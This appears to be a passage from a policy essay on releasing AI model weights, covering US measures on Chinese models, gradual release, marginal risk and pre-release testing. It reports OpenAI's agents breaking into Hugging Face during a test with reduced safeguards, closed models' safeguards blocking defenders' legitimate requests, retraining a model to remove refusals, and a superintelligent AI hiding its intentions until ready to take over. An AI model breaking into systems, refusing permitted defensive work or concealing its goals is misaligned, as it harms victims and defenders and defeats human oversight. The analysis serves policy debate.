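The government has arranged to test closed models, which their developers can still withdraw, but not open models, which nobody can recall once they are released. The exclusion makes some sense if open models trail closed ones that officials have already examined. Even then, officials would have seen the capabilities in models whose developers could monitor their users.

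Most of the other measures are about dependence on China. *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that on 19 October the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products, for fear of sending sensitive data to China. A pending bill would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (The Straits Times) describes a plan to make American companies say publicly when they use a Chinese model. In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, Uren (2026) says one reason companies use these models is that American ones can cost up to 30 times as much per token through a paid interface. His preferred remedy is better American open models.

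These measures might protect government data or help American developers compete. They would not stop a criminal from downloading a model, because he has no reason to disclose which model he uses or follow federal purchasing rules.

Two further steps deal more directly with dangerous capabilities. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November on Chinese developers renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in the House on 10 November, would require developers of covered models to let the National Security Agency examine the models before deployment. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and a developer could deploy its model if the government missed the deadline.

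Congress had not passed the bill by early December. Democrats won both chambers in November and will have more power to write AI rules from January. But Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry, and the accord he signed with AI companies in September is voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

### The case for releasing in small steps

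OpenAI has made the fullest case for gradual release, which it calls iterative deployment. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), its chief executive Sam Altman argued that a gradual transition would give people and institutions time to understand what was happening, experience AI's benefits and drawbacks, and put regulation in place. In 2025 the company contrasted this approach with its caution over GPT-2. It said it had once thought very powerful AI would arrive suddenly, and that it could only rehearse for that moment. It now expected a series of improving systems, so the way to make the next one safe was to learn from the current one.

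The argument begins with the limits of testing. Developers can't predict everything that millions of people will try, so they learn about some kinds of misuse only after release. The public also learns about these dangers through release. Few legislators will spend time on a danger that exists only in a laboratory, but they may act when constituents complain about it.

Supporters also claim that withholding a technology causes a larger shock later. That depends on how disruption grows with the size of the jump in capability. Suppose a model improves by four units over a year. If disruption is proportional to the jump, four one-unit releases cause the same total disruption as one four-unit release. But if disruption grows with the square of the jump, the four small releases together cause 4 units of disruption and the single large one causes 16. The second assumption is plausible where repairs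 depend on a few overworked people, as they did with PHP.

Releasing models in small steps helps only if people adapt between them. Governments took years to respond to fake intimate images, while leading AI developers now release new models every few months. No single company controls the size of the steps, as GLM-5.3's sudden jump in Anthropic's hardest exploit test showed. A developer can also reduce the eventual shock without a public release, by warning defenders or giving them the model first.

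Supporters of open weights also claim that defenders need tools as good as the attackers', and the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that July gave them an example. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* recounts that Hugging Face's staff turned to GLM-5.2 after safeguards on closed frontier models blocked their requests for help. Mishcon de Reya points out that the attack came from closed models whose safeguards OpenAI had reduced for a test, so the safeguards in force that week restrained only the defenders.

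### Access that a company can withdraw

In iterative deployment, OpenAI usually offers a model through its own servers, so it can restrict or withdraw the model if it proves too dangerous. A company that publishes weights can learn from what users choose to report, but it can't correct copies they have already downloaded.

Part of the case for gradual release applies to both hosted and open-weight models. The public finds out that convincing fake videos exist whether people make them on a company's servers or at home. But evidence that a company noticed misuse and fixed it, such as xAI's belated limits on Grok, supports only the release of hosted models.

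The July letter compared open weights with open-source software, which many people can inspect and improve. The comparison works for accidental faults, such as a model writing insecure code, because users will want the corrected version. But a safeguard against misuse protects other people from the user, so a user who intends harm won't install it.

Hugging Face's experience supports open weights more directly, because its staff used a downloaded model. It also supports giving defenders less restricted access to closed models, which Mishcon de Reya favours, provided there is accountability. AI companies would have to approve defenders in advance, since a firm under attack can't wait several days for a credentials check. Open weights would still be better for a hospital or law firm that can't send confidential files to another company. Neither of those benefits depends on the public having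 the newest model, since GLM-5.2 worked despite being months behind the best closed models.

### Four policies and their weak points

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan would put resilience first. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that many of the best defences lie outside the model. For example, email providers and browsers can block fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them. Such defences work against both open and closed models, don't require China's cooperation, and would still be useful if the predictions about AI turned out to be wrong.

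Some defences take longer to build than the lag lasts. If an open model gave many people the ability to cause a pandemic, hospital ventilation improvements due three years later would come too late. A policy of resilience therefore still benefits from delay, as Toner assumes in describing the adaptation buffer. It also needs funding, and governments often neglect defences against disasters that haven't happened yet.

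Joshua Saxe's policy of combining monitored access to the best closed models with more open American weights would give better tools to far more people than Project Glasswing did. But another model does little to help a volunteer maintainer who already has more reports of flaws than he can handle, and an attacker can use the same model without waiting for anyone to write or install a fix. Monitored access would give most defenders what they need while excluding at least some attackers, so the case for also publishing weights depends mainly on Saxe's view that attackers already have models nearly as good.

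In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a nonproliferation policy for AI. They compare AI that could help cause mass casualties with fissile material and chemical weapons, which governments try to keep away from terrorists. They think the United States and China share an interest in denying such AI to terrorists, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons, and their policy doesn't require keeping AI from every rival state.

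One company can defeat this policy by publishing weights. Chinese developers have kept doing so, and Kapoor's reasons for expecting diffusion suggest these developers would continue to improve even if the United States closed off its models. Nonproliferation would therefore need an agreement with China, at least on the most dangerous capabilities. The two governments have set up a dialogue on AI, though in October China was mainly citing it as a reason for Washington to lift the ban on DeepSeek. Without an agreement, chip controls might still slow Chinese developers.

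Scott Alexander would wait to campaign against open weights. He expects them to prove unsustainable eventually, but thinks a campaign now would use up political goodwill and fail. He argues that governments resist preparing for disasters but react strongly after them, so advocates should demand early action only when waiting for the first disaster would be too late. He puts a takeover by superintelligent AI in that category, because a clever adversary would hide its intentions until it was ready. He thinks criminal misuse is different because AI will make a bioterrorist twice as effective before it makes one a thousand times as effective, and even two deaths in an AI-assisted anthrax attack would cause a panic and a ban.

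This assumes that small harms come before large ones. Alexander himself raises the best objection, that bioterrorism is so rare and AI progress so fast that nobody may attempt an attack in the interval. An example with invented rates shows how much the frequency of attempts matters. If AI doubled attackers' effectiveness every four months, they would go from twice as effective to a thousand times as effective in about three years. The chance of no serious attempt in those three years would be about 55% if there were one every five years on average, but only 5% if there were one a year. Alexander thinks that AI will make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, which would bring the chance closer to 5%.

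Even then, somebody would have to notice the warning and understand it. A failed attack may never become public, and investigators may not be able to tell that a downloaded model helped. A ban would also leave existing copies in circulation. Alexander expected hacking alone to get the public's attention. Black October got that attention, but nobody publicly linked the damage to an open model, and the American measures that followed have mostly concerned dependence on China.

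### Testing for the worst case

Several proposals would publish some weights and withhold others. They differ in who makes the decision and on what evidence.

| Proposal | Who decides | Test | If a foreign developer doesn't take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case testing, as OpenAI did in 2025 | The developer | What the model can do after experts retrain it for misuse | Its open models make later releases look less risky by comparison |
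| Tiered release (Centre for Future Generations) | Developers, with evaluators and standards bodies | Evidence of safety, with more required for greater openness | Anyone can download its models, whatever tier they belong in |
| Scheduled release (Manhattan Institute) | Developers that accept the bargain, once independent evaluators approve | An independent risk evaluation | American open models compete with it |

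OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models before publishing their weights in August 2025. Ordinary safety tests check whether a model refuses dangerous requests, but they show little about its risks when users can remove the refusals. OpenAI's researchers therefore acted as a skilled attacker would, using a method they called malicious fine-tuning. They gave the larger model a web browser and retrained it to be as good as possible at biology tasks relevant to creating a threat. Separately, they trained it on hacking challenges.

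The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" danger level in both fields. It did slightly better than existing open models on some biology tests, but the researchers concluded that it didn't substantially advance what open models could do. Outside experts reviewed the method, and OpenAI decided to publish.

This test is much more informative than checking whether a model refuses. Few criminals could match OpenAI's training expertise, so the test was demanding in that respect. But it could only show what people knew how to get out of the model in 2025, and the weights will still be available when people know more. OpenAI, which wanted to release the model, also chose the threshold and judged the result. An independent evaluator could run the same test if the developer gave it enough computing power to retrain the model properly.

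### Marginal risk

The comparison with existing open models tests marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a framework for assessing it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). The framework helps developers avoid the common mistake of counting the whole danger of a piece of knowledge as a danger of the model, even when that knowledge is in every university library.

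Small increases in risk add up when every developer makes the same comparison in turn. Suppose each new open model adds 10% to the risk from the models already available, and everyone agrees that 10% is acceptable. After ten releases the risk is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6 times the original level, although no developer approved an increase of that size. The same thing could happen with GPT-2's four versions, but at least a single company made all of those decisions. When the decisions are spread across several companies in different countries, each can truthfully say that its own release changed little.

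Competition between developers of closed models creates a similar pressure. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, conclude that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions limit how much OpenAI could relax its requirements, but a rival could then point to OpenAI's change to justify relaxing its own.

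Evaluators could avoid the problem by measuring every release against a fixed date, or against a fixed level of danger, such as whether the model lets a novice complete a particular harmful task. But if a foreign company has already published a model above that level, a company that withholds a similar one denies its customers the benefits and protects hardly anyone. An evaluator probably needs both the marginal risk, to judge what one company would achieve by withholding its model, and the total risk, to judge whether governments need to do something that no company can do alone.

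### Tiers and timetables

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, proposes that a model's openness depend on demonstrated safety instead of ideology or commercial pressure. A developer might first offer access through its own servers, then give the weights to approved researchers, and publish them only if the evidence still indicated that the model was safe. This gives developers options between keeping a model closed and releasing it to everyone. It requires shared standards for moving from one stage to the next, but the think tank found that developers and governments had none.

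The middle tier is vulnerable to leaks, as happened with Meta's first Llama model. Researchers could instead work on the developer's computers without taking a copy of the weights, but they would then need the developer's permission for experiments that might embarrass it.

American laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can work together against security threats, including distillation. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York, proposes giving them that protection if they publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. Businesses could then plan around American models, and Chinese ones would lose some of their appeal. A company that didn't want the legal protection could stay out.

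The institute concedes that suitable models may fall in a narrow range, because they must be good enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and of little use to rivals who want to copy a company's technology. If the best Chinese open models trail the frontier by the measured lag of about four months, an "older" American model will usually have to be less than four months old when its weights come out to beat them.

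Suppose Anthropic had agreed to such a schedule and Claude Mythos Preview had come up for release in September 2026, five months after its announcement. An evaluator with a fixed limit on hacking ability might well have refused, and customers who wanted an open model that capable would have used GLM-5.3. An evaluator who considered only marginal risk might have approved it because GLM-5.3 was already available and nearly as good at writing exploits, so Z.ai's decision in August would have largely determined the decision about the American model.
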